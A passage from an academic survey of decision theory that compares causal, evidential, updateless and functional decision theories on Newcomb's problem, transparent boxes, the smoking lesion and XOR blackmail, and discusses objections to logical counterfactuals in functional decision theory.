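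An instruction to count only causal effects is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which variable's effects count. Decision theories differ in which variable in the graph they intervene on. Orthodox CDT intervenes on the act. Other theories intervene on the decision that produces the act, or on the decision rule, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. The choice of variable changes the answer in Newcomb's problem, but not in the smoking lesion problem, as long as neither the decision nor the rule affects the agent's genes.

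More than one of these points may matter. If so, acting rationally would be different from having a rational decision rule, and an agent in Newcomb's problem could not do both. This pluralist view explains why each side finds its own argument obvious, but it gives the agent two correct answers and no guidance on which to choose.

### Spohn's reflexive models

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) defends one-boxing by adding the agent's decision to the graph as a separate variable. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since the 1970s and still regards the new argument as a form of CDT.

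The argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, the agent intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make the agent feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and nothing the agent does after midnight affects the payment. By noon the agent will have no reason to drink, and an agent who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

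Spohn's ordinary decision graph for this puzzle contains the act, the scan and their consequences, but not the intention. No arrows lead into the act, because Spohn thinks a model for making a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. The scan does not depend on the drinking, so the agent should refuse the toxin.

A "reflexive" graph adds a decision node, which stands for all the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. If the agent decides at noon, this node influences only the act, and refusing to drink is still best. But the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. A decision made that early influences both the scan and the act, provided that being decided includes not reconsidering. The best early decision is to drink, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, and at noon the agent carries it out.

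Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. In the graph behind Eells's tickle defence, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and an agent who knows its own decision should take both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown factor and draws an arrow from the decision to the prediction. In his graph, deciding to take one box makes it likely that the million is there.

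To recover an ordinary decision graph, Spohn deletes the decision node in two steps:

1. Deleting a common cause leaves its effects correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. By the usual convention this arrow runs from the earlier variable to the later one, here from the prediction to the act.
2. The agent then removes every arrow that leads into the act, as in Pearl's method. This would remove the new arrow, and the correlation with it. Spohn therefore reverses the convention for the effects of a decision, so that the arrow runs from the act to the prediction whatever their order in time.

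Spohn calls the result a "shadow arrow". It represents the common cause that the smaller graph omits, not an influence of the act on the past. An agent who maximises expected utility in the smaller graph takes one box.

Spohn's approach differs from EDT because most evidential correlations do not come from the decision. Spohn compares two versions of the smoking story. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire should smoke, because the correlation does not come from the decision. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke.

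The reversed arrow needs a better defence than Spohn's, which is that it should not matter whether the decision's other effects happen before or after the act. That seems right, but dropping the arrow in both cases would meet this requirement equally well. Suppose a decision to lie makes someone blush a moment after speaking, and would have done so even if they had failed to speak. The blush comes after the lie but is not an effect of it, so an orthodox causal theorist would ignore it when evaluating the act.

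Eells's screening argument also applies to Spohn's graph. The act and the prediction are connected only through the decision, so they are independent for an agent who is certain what its decision is. Spohn requires the agent to have this certainty when deciding. If the agent used it in the calculation, two-boxing would again be better by $1,000. Spohn avoids this result because deleting the decision node also deletes the agent's certainty about the decision. This step is reasonable if, as Spohn thinks, beliefs about one's present choice are no use in making it. A reader who sides with Rabinowicz or Hájek on that question has less reason to accept the step.

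The best-known objections concern timing. Kavka's scientist explicitly asks for an early decision, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, too late for a decision to influence the prediction. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and that deliberation merely reveals the commitment, just as people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be a weak part of his account but insists that it is the only one.

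The comparison supports less than Spohn needs. A person who has never heard of the boxes may well have a settled way of making choices, and a predictor could detect it. But a decision node contains beliefs and desires about this particular choice, which the person cannot have before learning of the choice. The predictor is better described as detecting a decision rule, which an agent can have long before first applying it.

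### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues put the rule into the graph by using a mechanised causal graph, which has object-level variables and mechanism variables. The object-level variables are the familiar ones, such as the act, the prediction and the payoff. Each has exactly one mechanism variable as a parent, whose value sets the object-level variable's probabilities given its object-level parents. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism of the prediction is whatever determines how the predictor forecasts.

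In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has one arrow to the act and another to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction. The act and the prediction together determine the payoff. The rule explains why the act and the prediction are correlated, so the graph no longer needs a vaguely specified disposition to explain it.

As before, EDT conditions on the act and CDT intervenes on it. FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction.

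MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two dimensions. The first is whether a theory conditions, intervenes in an ordinary causal graph, or intervenes in a graph that also includes logical dependence. The second is whether it is updateful, evaluating acts given what the agent has observed, or updateless, evaluating whole rules without conditioning on any observation. This gives six theories. In the table, "obs" stands for the agent's observations and E(U given …) for expected utility. The last column covers a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code.

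| Theory | Quantity it maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given act, obs) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(act), obs) in a causal graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U given do(act), obs) in a logical-causal graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U given rule) | one box | one box | cooperate |
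| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(rule)) in a causal graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E(U given do(rule)) in a logical-causal graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the theory closest to Spohn's proposal. It uses only physical causation, and it recommends one-boxing because the agent's rule was one of the physical causes of the prediction. It differs from FDT only in the twin case, because the twin's rule is not a physical effect of the agent's. So in both box problems, FDT recommends one-boxing because it evaluates rules, not because of its unusual notion of dependence.

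Updateful FDT was new, as far as MacDermott and colleagues knew. Its formula looks the same as CDT's, but its graph is different. In this graph, choosing an act counts as fixing the decision rule, so the arrow runs from the act to the rule. The act can therefore affect the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

The six theories also need different kinds of evidence. A follower of EDT can learn the relevant probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they saw, did and won. A follower of CDT needs a randomised experiment, in which an outsider assigns acts to agents in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would instead assign decision rules at random, early enough for the predictor to notice. Updateless EDT needs only observations, but they must cover agents' decision rules as well as their acts. Nobody yet knows how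 to run the corresponding experiment for FDT, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute. They think the two disagree only about problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

### When the agent can see the million

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem separates updateful from updateless theories. In the form that MacDermott and colleagues use, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second exactly when it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. The prediction is about one part of the agent's decision rule, so the graph needs no arrow from the act to the prediction. It does need an arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing.

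A rule for this problem specifies what the agent does if it sees a full box and what it does if it sees an empty one. There are four such rules. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent would respond to a full box.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | $990,010 |
| one box | one box | $990,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $11,000 |
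| both boxes | one box | $10,010 |

An agent who always takes both boxes finds the second one empty 99% of the time and wins $1,000. In the other 1% of cases, the predictor has wrongly filled it and the agent wins $1,001,000. The average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Suppose instead that the agent has made a binding commitment to take only the second box if it is full. The predictor foresees this 99% of the time, and in the remaining cases the agent is free to take the $1,000. The average is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Before the prediction, the commitment is therefore worth up to $979,010 to the agent.

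EDT and CDT both recommend buying the commitment in advance, and both recommend that an agent who sees a full box without having committed take the extra $1,000. Once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the second box is empty, because conditioning on the prediction blocks the path in the graph that made the act informative in the ordinary problem. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind even without a prior commitment, because it follows the rule it would have wanted to commit to.

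Switching from acts to rules would not by itself produce this result. Suppose an agent evaluates rules but conditions on having seen the million. Every rule that then takes one box yields $1,000,000 and every rule that takes both yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. Evaluating acts without conditioning on the observation does not help a causal theorist either, because intervening on the act does not change the prediction, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the prediction was. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to act as it would have committed to act must evaluate rules instead of acts and must do so without conditioning on what it has observed.

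The average of $990,010 includes the situation where the box is empty. An agent who sees a million dollars in the box knows it is not in that situation, so it is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 with no uncertainty left. Frank Arntzenius has called people who take one box here insane. An updateless theorist can answer that agents who would take both boxes hardly ever see a full one. That is true, and it is a good reason to want the updateless rule before seeing the box. We can still ask whether it is also a reason to follow the rule afterwards. The same question arose with Spohn's account of the ordinary problem, but here the agent can see that following the rule will cost it $1,000.

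### Choosing a theory for a whole population

The expected payoffs in the last table depend on how much the predictor responds to the agent's rule. Sjölander proposes measuring this with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term that stands for everything else that influences it. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. The values of the error terms determine everything the agent does and everything that happens to it.

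Two unusual variables in the graph are D, the decision theory an agent follows, and M, the agent's subjective model of the population, which may be wrong. Decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective but rarely explain how these relate to the frequencies that determine agents' payoffs. Sjölander separates the two, so an agent's act depends on M and its payoff depends on the facts.

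U(a) is the utility an agent would get if something outside the model set its act to a. EDT chooses the act with the highest average utility among agents who perform it. CDT chooses the act with the highest average U(a) over the whole population. Sjölander adds "personal decision theory" (PDT), which chooses the act with the highest U(a) for this particular agent. All three theories use M to determine these values.

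To compare decision theories, Sjölander takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could teach everyone the same theory. He measures each theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if the whole population's decision theory were set to d. Setting the theory this way corresponds to the experiment that updateless CDT needs, in which someone assigns rules instead of acts.

Sjölander's optimality results assume first that the part of M each theory uses is correct, and second that a person's decision theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose. Under the first assumption, followers of EDT all choose the same act among themselves, as do followers of CDT, because they use the same facts about the same population. Under both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes one act for everyone. This is because, if only the act matters,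 the average utility under a theory that prescribes act a for everyone is the average of U(a), and CDT picks the act for which that average is highest.

PDT does at least as well as every other theory because it can assign different acts to different people. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% abstaining, and that the better option is worth 1 to each person and the worse option 0. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke, for an average of 0.6, whereas under PDT each person would take their better option, for an average of 1.

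It is unsurprising that people with a correct model of their own U(a) do best, because that model contains the exact consequences of every available act, including whether they would get cancer. The contrast with CDT also depends partly on how CDT is defined. Most causal decision theorists would want an agent to use everything it knows about itself, and would not tell someone who is allergic to a drug to take it just because it helps the average patient. Sjölander suspects that some authors have used "CDT" to mean something like PDT, but found no clear statement of it.

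In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails. A predictor who picks up signs of the agent's decision theory fills the box accordingly, so the theory influences the payoff through the prediction as well as through the act. The theorems then don't determine which theory is best, so one has to calculate it.

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecasts both boxes and 0 if it forecasts one. The payoff is xA + z(1 − Y). Setting everyone's theory to d gives

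E(U(d)) = x × P(A = 1 under d) + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 under d)).

Followers of CDT always take both boxes. So do followers of PDT, since each of them would gain x by doing so. Followers of EDT take one box if the predictor's record is good enough. Therefore

E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 under CDT))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − P(Y = 1 under EDT)).

Let Δ be the difference that the theory makes to the prediction, P(Y = 1 under CDT) − P(Y = 1 under EDT). Subtracting the second line from the first gives x − zΔ, so CDT does better when

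Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. Some possible predictors show how the comparison works.

| What the predictor responds to | P(Y = 1 under CDT) | P(Y = 1 under EDT) | Δ | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only age, sex and education | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Mostly these, with faint traces of the theory | 0.5003 | 0.4997 | 0.0006 | $500,300 | $500,700 |
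| Detailed signs of how the agent decides | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The first and last predictors could have the same record. Suppose education strongly influences which decision theory people follow, and half the population takes one box. A predictor who looks only at education and similar facts might then predict both one-boxers and two-boxers correctly 90% of the time. One-boxers would win an average of $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, as with a predictor who studies how each agent decides. But teaching everyone EDT wouldn't change their educational background, so it would leave the boxes as full as before and cost each person $1,000.

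EDT applies the same threshold to a different quantity, recommending one box when P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) is greater than x/z. This difference is the gap in P(Y = 1) between one-boxers and two-boxers in the existing population, whatever produced it. When the predictor looks at education, the gap is 0.8 and Δ is zero.

One objection is that the followers of EDT in this example are relying on statistics that the policy has made obsolete. Once everyone takes one box, the record contains no two-boxers to compare them with. Sjölander notes a related circularity and resolves it by saying that an agent's model exists before the act and helps to cause it. That explains how the calculation is possible, but not which population a follower of EDT should learn from after the policy changes.

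The example also qualifies the table of six theories. Updateless CDT takes one box only because the graph contains an arrow from the rule to the predictor's mechanism. If the predictor uses only the agent's education, intervening on the rule does not change the prediction, and updateless CDT takes both boxes. Updateless EDT still takes one, because an agent's rule is evidence about its education. The two theories therefore disagree about an ordinary kind of predictor. This problem resembles the smoking lesion, with education in place of the gene, but it is well defined.

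Sjölander's formula also covers theories on which people should randomise. If people who follow a theory take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts both boxes with probability q(p), their average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). When q rises slowly at first and faster later, the best p is the one at which q rises at a rate of x/z. If the predictor instead forecasts whichever act is more likely, someone who takes both boxes with probability 0.49 always finds the million and wins $1,000,490 on average. Nozick rules this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for people who randomise.

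### "Why ain'cha rich?"

"Why Ain'cha Rich?" (Lewis, 1981) discusses the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers. One-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and everyone could have foreseen this. One-boxers argue that if two-boxing is so smart, it should not make people predictably poorer.

Causal theorists usually answer that most two-boxers faced an empty box and took all the money there was. Spohn once accepted this answer but now finds it self-pitying. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) turns a similar complaint into a short play. While showing a possible donor around a laboratory for causal decision-making, Professor Causey sticks a finger in an electrical socket, gets a shock, and carries on with the tour.

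Sjölander's model shows that the winnings alone cannot settle the matter. One-boxers are equally rich whether the predictor looks at education or studies how each agent decides, but their theory makes them rich only in the second case. The taunt is justified when Δ is above x/z. Below that, the one-boxers were lucky in their education, and each lost $1,000 by one-boxing.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that EDT's success in the ordinary problem does not generalise. When the boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both and end up as poor as followers of CDT, while people whose theory recommends one box in both versions end up richer. So if wealth is the test, it counts against EDT as well as CDT, and a good record in the ordinary problem is weak evidence for a general theory of choice.

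Greene thinks the taunt is about what one should vary in an experiment. If an experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, whether or not the agent can see inside them. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory and lets the predictor examine the result, theories that recommend one box earn far more, again whether or not the agent can see inside. Both experiments measure causal effects, so a causal theorist can reach either answer by choosing what to vary. On this view, Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor way to decide between evidential and causal expected utility.

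One-boxers can claim to be richer only if they also assume that the predictor is in fact accurate. In his original story, Nozick stipulates only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't imply that the predictor is accurate or that anyone wins a million. Greene therefore tests theories in imaginary experiments where the agent's credences match the objective chances. This condition is close to Sjölander's assumption that the subjective models are correct.

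Greene also rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who took a flu treatment would not show that the treatment was bad. Sjölander similarly assumes that two theories which prescribe the same act lead to the same predictions. Without some restriction of this kind, one could make any theory win by inventing a demon that favours it.

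The experiment that varies theories also gives sensible results in other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, nobody's decision theory affects their genes, so theories that recommend abstaining only deprive people of a pleasure. In Death in Damascus, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, and the best theory recommends going to the nicer city or, if someone offers a coin whose flip Death cannot predict, buying it. Greene nonetheless suspects that no theory would do best in every fair experiment. If he is right, the taunt could show at most that one theory is better than another for a given range of problems.

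A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. Greene says that those who think rationality is about the effects of acts should simply admit that rational agents sometimes end up poorer. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024) makes this easier to admit by arguing that people who miss out in this way look absurd, which is a drawback, but are not irrational. The theorist can also agree that a school should teach one-boxing to children whom a predictor will examine later, while denying that a rule it is good to have been taught is always good to follow.

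Several philosophers have tried to justify that last step, and each of them has to say from what point in time the agent should evaluate its plan:

- David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. This favours one box if the earlier time is before the prediction and two boxes if it is after, and Gauthier did not say which to use.
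- Edward McClennen tied the time to an actual resolution. An agent who resolved to take one box before the prediction should do so. An agent who first hears about the boxes after the prediction has made no resolution and takes both.
- Christopher Meacham replaced the actual resolution with a hypothetical one. An agent should follow the strategy to which it would have bound itself on the basis of its initial credences, before it had any evidence.

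Meacham's version avoids the need for advance warning, but Greene raises a problem for it. Suppose the prediction is made at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence does not know whether that time has passed. If it has not, binding itself to one-boxing gains the agent $999,000 with a near-perfect predictor. If it has, the agent loses $1,000. A causal theorist should therefore choose one-boxing only if the probability that the prediction is still to come is above 0.001. It is unclear what could determine this probability for an agent with no evidence, and an earlier prediction date could lower it enough to make two-boxing the recommended choice.

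A prediction made before the agent was born is harder to handle, because nothing the agent does, including adopting a decision theory, can have influenced it. In Greene's terms, an experiment on such a case would measure the success of whatever produces agents and would not show how an agent should decide. Yet the predictor may still have predicted this agent's choice correctly, and one-boxers may still be the ones who get rich. An argument for taking one box here cannot rely on the physical effects of the decision rule. Greene suggests that FDT might do better, because an agent using it asks what would follow if its decision function had a different output, and the answer need not depend on when anything happened.

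## Logical dependence in functional decision theory

FDT treats a choice as the result of a calculation. An accurate predictor must have worked out the same result in some form, so FDT can connect the choice even with a forecast made before the agent was born. Similarly, two working calculators that add the same numbers show the same total, although neither affects the other.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

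*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) uses two calculating machines to show what an ordinary causal graph leaves out. Mayan engineers multiply 758,439 by 990,452 on a device of cords and pegs, and Chinese cartographers multiply the same numbers on an automatic abacus. An observer who doesn't know the product thinks its third digit is as likely to be odd as even. If she sees an odd digit on the abacus, she should be almost certain that the Mayan device shows one too. But the two cultures have had no contact, so no arrow in a causal graph joins the results. Adding each machine's physical state to the graph does not solve the problem. Once she knows that both machines multiply correctly, the Causal Markov Condition implies that their results are independent, even though she still doesn't know the product.

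The missing variable is the product itself. A logical node stands for a mathematical fact that the person drawing the graph is unsure about, with an arrow to every physical event that depends on it. With this node in the graph, an odd digit on one machine makes an odd digit on the other almost certain.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) applied the idea to agents. An agent that follows this theory groups the events in its graph that result from the same calculation, and puts one logical node above each group. One of these nodes is the output of the agent's own decision procedure. The agent intervenes on this node instead of on its act, and follows the arrows to everything that depends on that node.

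Yudkowsky took up Nozick's question about how Newcomb's problem differs from the medical cases. In Yudkowsky's medical case, chewing gum protects against throat abscesses, but a gene that causes abscesses also makes people chew gum. A causal decision theorist who hears about Newcomb's problem in advance would commit to taking one box, because the predictor will notice the commitment. He has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that wouldn't change his genes. A two-boxer can accept this difference but reply that it disappears once the predictor has finished. Yudkowsky can deny this, because the output of a calculation doesn't depend on when it is carried out.

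Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identify two ideas in it. The agent chooses a whole decision rule without conditioning on its observations, and it evaluates each rule by supposing that its algorithm outputs that rule. They argue that the agent needs both. In their example, a researcher steals an AI system's original source code and uses it to predict whether the system would give in to blackmail. She can release a virus that will cost the system $150 million unless it pays her $100 million, but she will do so only if she expects payment. After the theft, the system can rewrite itself so that it never pays.

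If the system counts only physical effects, it sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because doing so now cannot change what the researcher reads in the old code. If it is certain that she expects payment, it would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since the rewrite would make it refuse, and refusing costs $50 million more than paying. A system that supposes a different output of its algorithm must also suppose that the researcher predicts differently, so it rewrites itself.

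Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) stated these ideas more generally in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Their slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action".

### Newcomb's problem node by node

Let F(x) be the output of the agent's decision function when the agent observes x, and let V be its utility. FDT is the rule to choose the act a with the highest value of

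E(V | do(F(x) = a)),

where the intervention takes place in a graph that shows logical as well as causal dependence. The function's inputs also include the agent's credences and the graph itself, so the graph contains a node that refers to the graph. This is harmless, because the agent can name the node without knowing its value.

The formula differs from CDT's in two ways. A follower of FDT sets the output that determines the act, rather than the act itself as in CDT. And on observing y instead of x, a follower of FDT sets F(y) instead of F(x), whereas a follower of CDT conditions on y.

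In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe, so the graph has a single node F, with arrows to the act and to the prediction. An arrow runs from the prediction to the opaque box, and the box and the act together determine the payoff. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent works through the nodes in order:

| Node | F set to "one box" | F set to "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Act | one box | both boxes |
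| Probability of a "one box" prediction | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the opaque box is full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Expected payoff | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

EDT gives the same figures here, but it requires each act to have a probability above zero, and FDT does not. Under FDT, an agent that is nearly certain it will take one box can be 99% sure that the million is there and should still not take both. To evaluate taking both, it has to suppose a different output of F, and in that supposition the box is probably empty.

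In the smoking lesion problem, F has an arrow to the act but none to cancer, so FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares have to add some detail to get this result. If the lesion works by making people like smoking, then agents with and without it put different utilities into their decision functions. An agent who cannot tell which utilities she has does not know which output controls her act. If she supposes that the output for smoke-lovers is "smoke", then under that supposition she gains $1,000 if she has the lesion, and her probability of having it is unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the problem, because it is hard to make sense of an agent so ignorant of her own desires.

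FDT therefore answers Nozick's question with one formula, but it needs different graphs for the predictor and the lesion. A causal decision theorist can relabel one graph to cover both. A follower of FDT must first decide that the prediction depends on F and that the cancer doesn't.

Levinstein and Soares also offer a new case against CDT. Death, a perfect predictor, will look for a traveller in Damascus, in Aleppo or on Mount Olympus. Dying in either city is worth 0 and surviving there is worth 1,000. Dying on Olympus is worth 500, because she gets to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −1. Wherever Death is, both cities are better than Olympus, so no standard version of CDT allows her to climb. A traveller who follows FDT climbs and gets 500, while one who follows CDT dies in a city and gets 0. However, one-boxing is already causally dominated in Newcomb's problem, so a convinced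 two-boxer can give the same reply to both cases.

### XOR Blackmail

Against EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a case that self-knowledge cannot cure, as the tickle defence may cure the smoking lesion. They took one from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

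- she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or
- she has termites and would refuse.

The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) Suppose that one house in ten has termites.

| What she would do on receiving the letter | Termites (probability 0.1) | No termites (probability 0.9) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
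| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives and she follows EDT, conditioning on the letter and on each act. If she pays, she certainly has no termites, so V(pay) = −$1,000. If she refuses, she certainly has them, so V(refuse) = −$1,000,000. She therefore pays. Knowing her own desires perfectly would not change this, because the correlation does not come from a hidden desire. She would refuse only if she were already certain of refusing, in which case paying would have no defined value.

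Under CDT, paying has no effect on the termites. If p is her credence that she has them, U(pay) = −$1,000,000p − $1,000 and U(refuse) = −$1,000,000p, so she refuses. Under FDT she also refuses, but she decides by supposing each output of her decision function for the case in which she sees the letter and comparing the two rows of the table. A different output would change when the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites, so she loses $100,000 on average if she refuses and $100,900 if she pays. *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts the $1,000 payment even when no letter comes, which makes the difference $1,000 instead of $900 but doesn't change the ranking.

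Paying can cost far more. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI system that trades shares has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and the letter asks for $100 million. A system that would pay receives the letter 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a system that would refuse.

The letter is a collider, a common effect of the termites and the homeowner's decision function. Before it arrives, what she would do is no evidence about termites. Conditioning on the letter creates a correlation between the two, as conditioning on Muggsy's height did in Stern's example. People disposed to pay have termites exactly as often as people disposed to refuse, although a defender of EDT can point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites. The letter depends logically on her decision function,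 whereas the termites are correlated with that function's output only among people who receive the letter. Once she has read the letter, EDT cannot distinguish this correlation from logical dependence.

### Supposing something impossible

A deterministic function could not have had different outputs. If F outputs "one box", then "F outputs both boxes" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". A logical counterfactual is a conditional about what would follow if such a falsehood were true, and FDT uses one to evaluate each act the agent does not choose. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They concede that nobody knows how to define one, so their formula assumes that the agent already has a graph of the logical dependences. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl explained how to infer causal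 arrows from observation and experiment, and no comparable method exists for logical arrows.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If F actually outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" implies every claim, including that the second box is empty and that it holds a million.

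Restricting what follows from the supposition creates another difficulty. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic under the supposition, and basic arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Its credences then violate the laws of probability, which require it to be certain of whatever its certainties entail. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility from simpler conditions on preference, extends to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent credences. The theorem also assumes that if we suppose the agent chooses an act, then under that supposition it performs the act. This can fail in a blackmail case, because if F had output "refuse", there might have been no threat and so no refusal.

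Schwarz also asks whether F's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in one problem were different. If they would not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some unrelated problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be contradictory, and that an agent needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded. But a mathematician reasoning from an unsettled conjecture does not know that it is false, whereas a follower of FDT can see that it will take one box and still has to assign a definite value to taking two.

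One could try to avoid impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible. But the predictor forecast the output of the agent's actual function, so the agent must also suppose that forecasts of that function would come out differently, which is the original problem. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is also possible and seems adequate when the predictor has examined the agent. But this gives no obvious reason to suppose anything different about a forecast made before the agent existed, or about a stranger who happens to reason in the same way.

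### Proofs and graphs

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make logical counterfactuals precise. One replaces them with ordinary proofs. It represents the world as a program E that computes an outcome, and the agent as a program A that computes a decision rule. A search procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and rule r, it looks for a proof in arithmetic that if A outputs r, then E outputs o, and it selects the first rule for which it finds such a proof.

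In the stolen code case, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150 million dollars. The search finds no proof that paying leads to 0, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the researcher's prediction is the output of A, and if that output is "refuse" she releases no virus. It therefore selects refusal. The search identifies the agent's copies in the course of the proof, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

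But the method fails for very simple programs. Suppose there are three rules, "high", "medium" and "low", which pay 3, 2 and 1, and A is a program that always outputs "low". Then one can prove that A does not output "medium". In ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so one can also prove that if A outputs "medium", then E outputs 3. If the search checks "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the best rule.

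The problem does not arise when A is the search itself. If arithmetic could prove that the search never selects some rule, it could also prove that this rule leads to the best outcome, and the search might then select it and contradict the proof. So, if arithmetic is consistent, it contains no such proof. This argument avoids the problem for the agent's own choice, but it does not explain in general what would have happened if a program had done something else. The method also needs unlimited power to determine whether proofs exist, and it does not work when an outcome depends on chance.

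The other attempt is the graph that FDT uses. Drawing it requires recognising the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even if another system runs it in a different programming language or in disguise. The graph must also represent partial dependence. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph has arrows to this opponent from the agent's algorithm and from a source of chance, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no procedure that would produce it. Altair also lists the placement of logical nodes as an open problem.

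Both methods therefore start from a stipulation about what computes what. In the graph, the stipulation is the arrows leaving F. The proof search also relies on one, though less obviously, because someone has to supply the world as a program. A molecular description of the world does not specify which molecules are calculating A, and the search could find different copies depending on how that description is translated into a program.

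### When two processes compute one function

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that no fact determines whether this stipulation is correct. Imagine a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes the negative of each sum if its users read the sign as we do, but the same function as ours if they use the sign to mark positive numbers. The physical process is the same either way. If a predictor's simulation can be reinterpreted like this, FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

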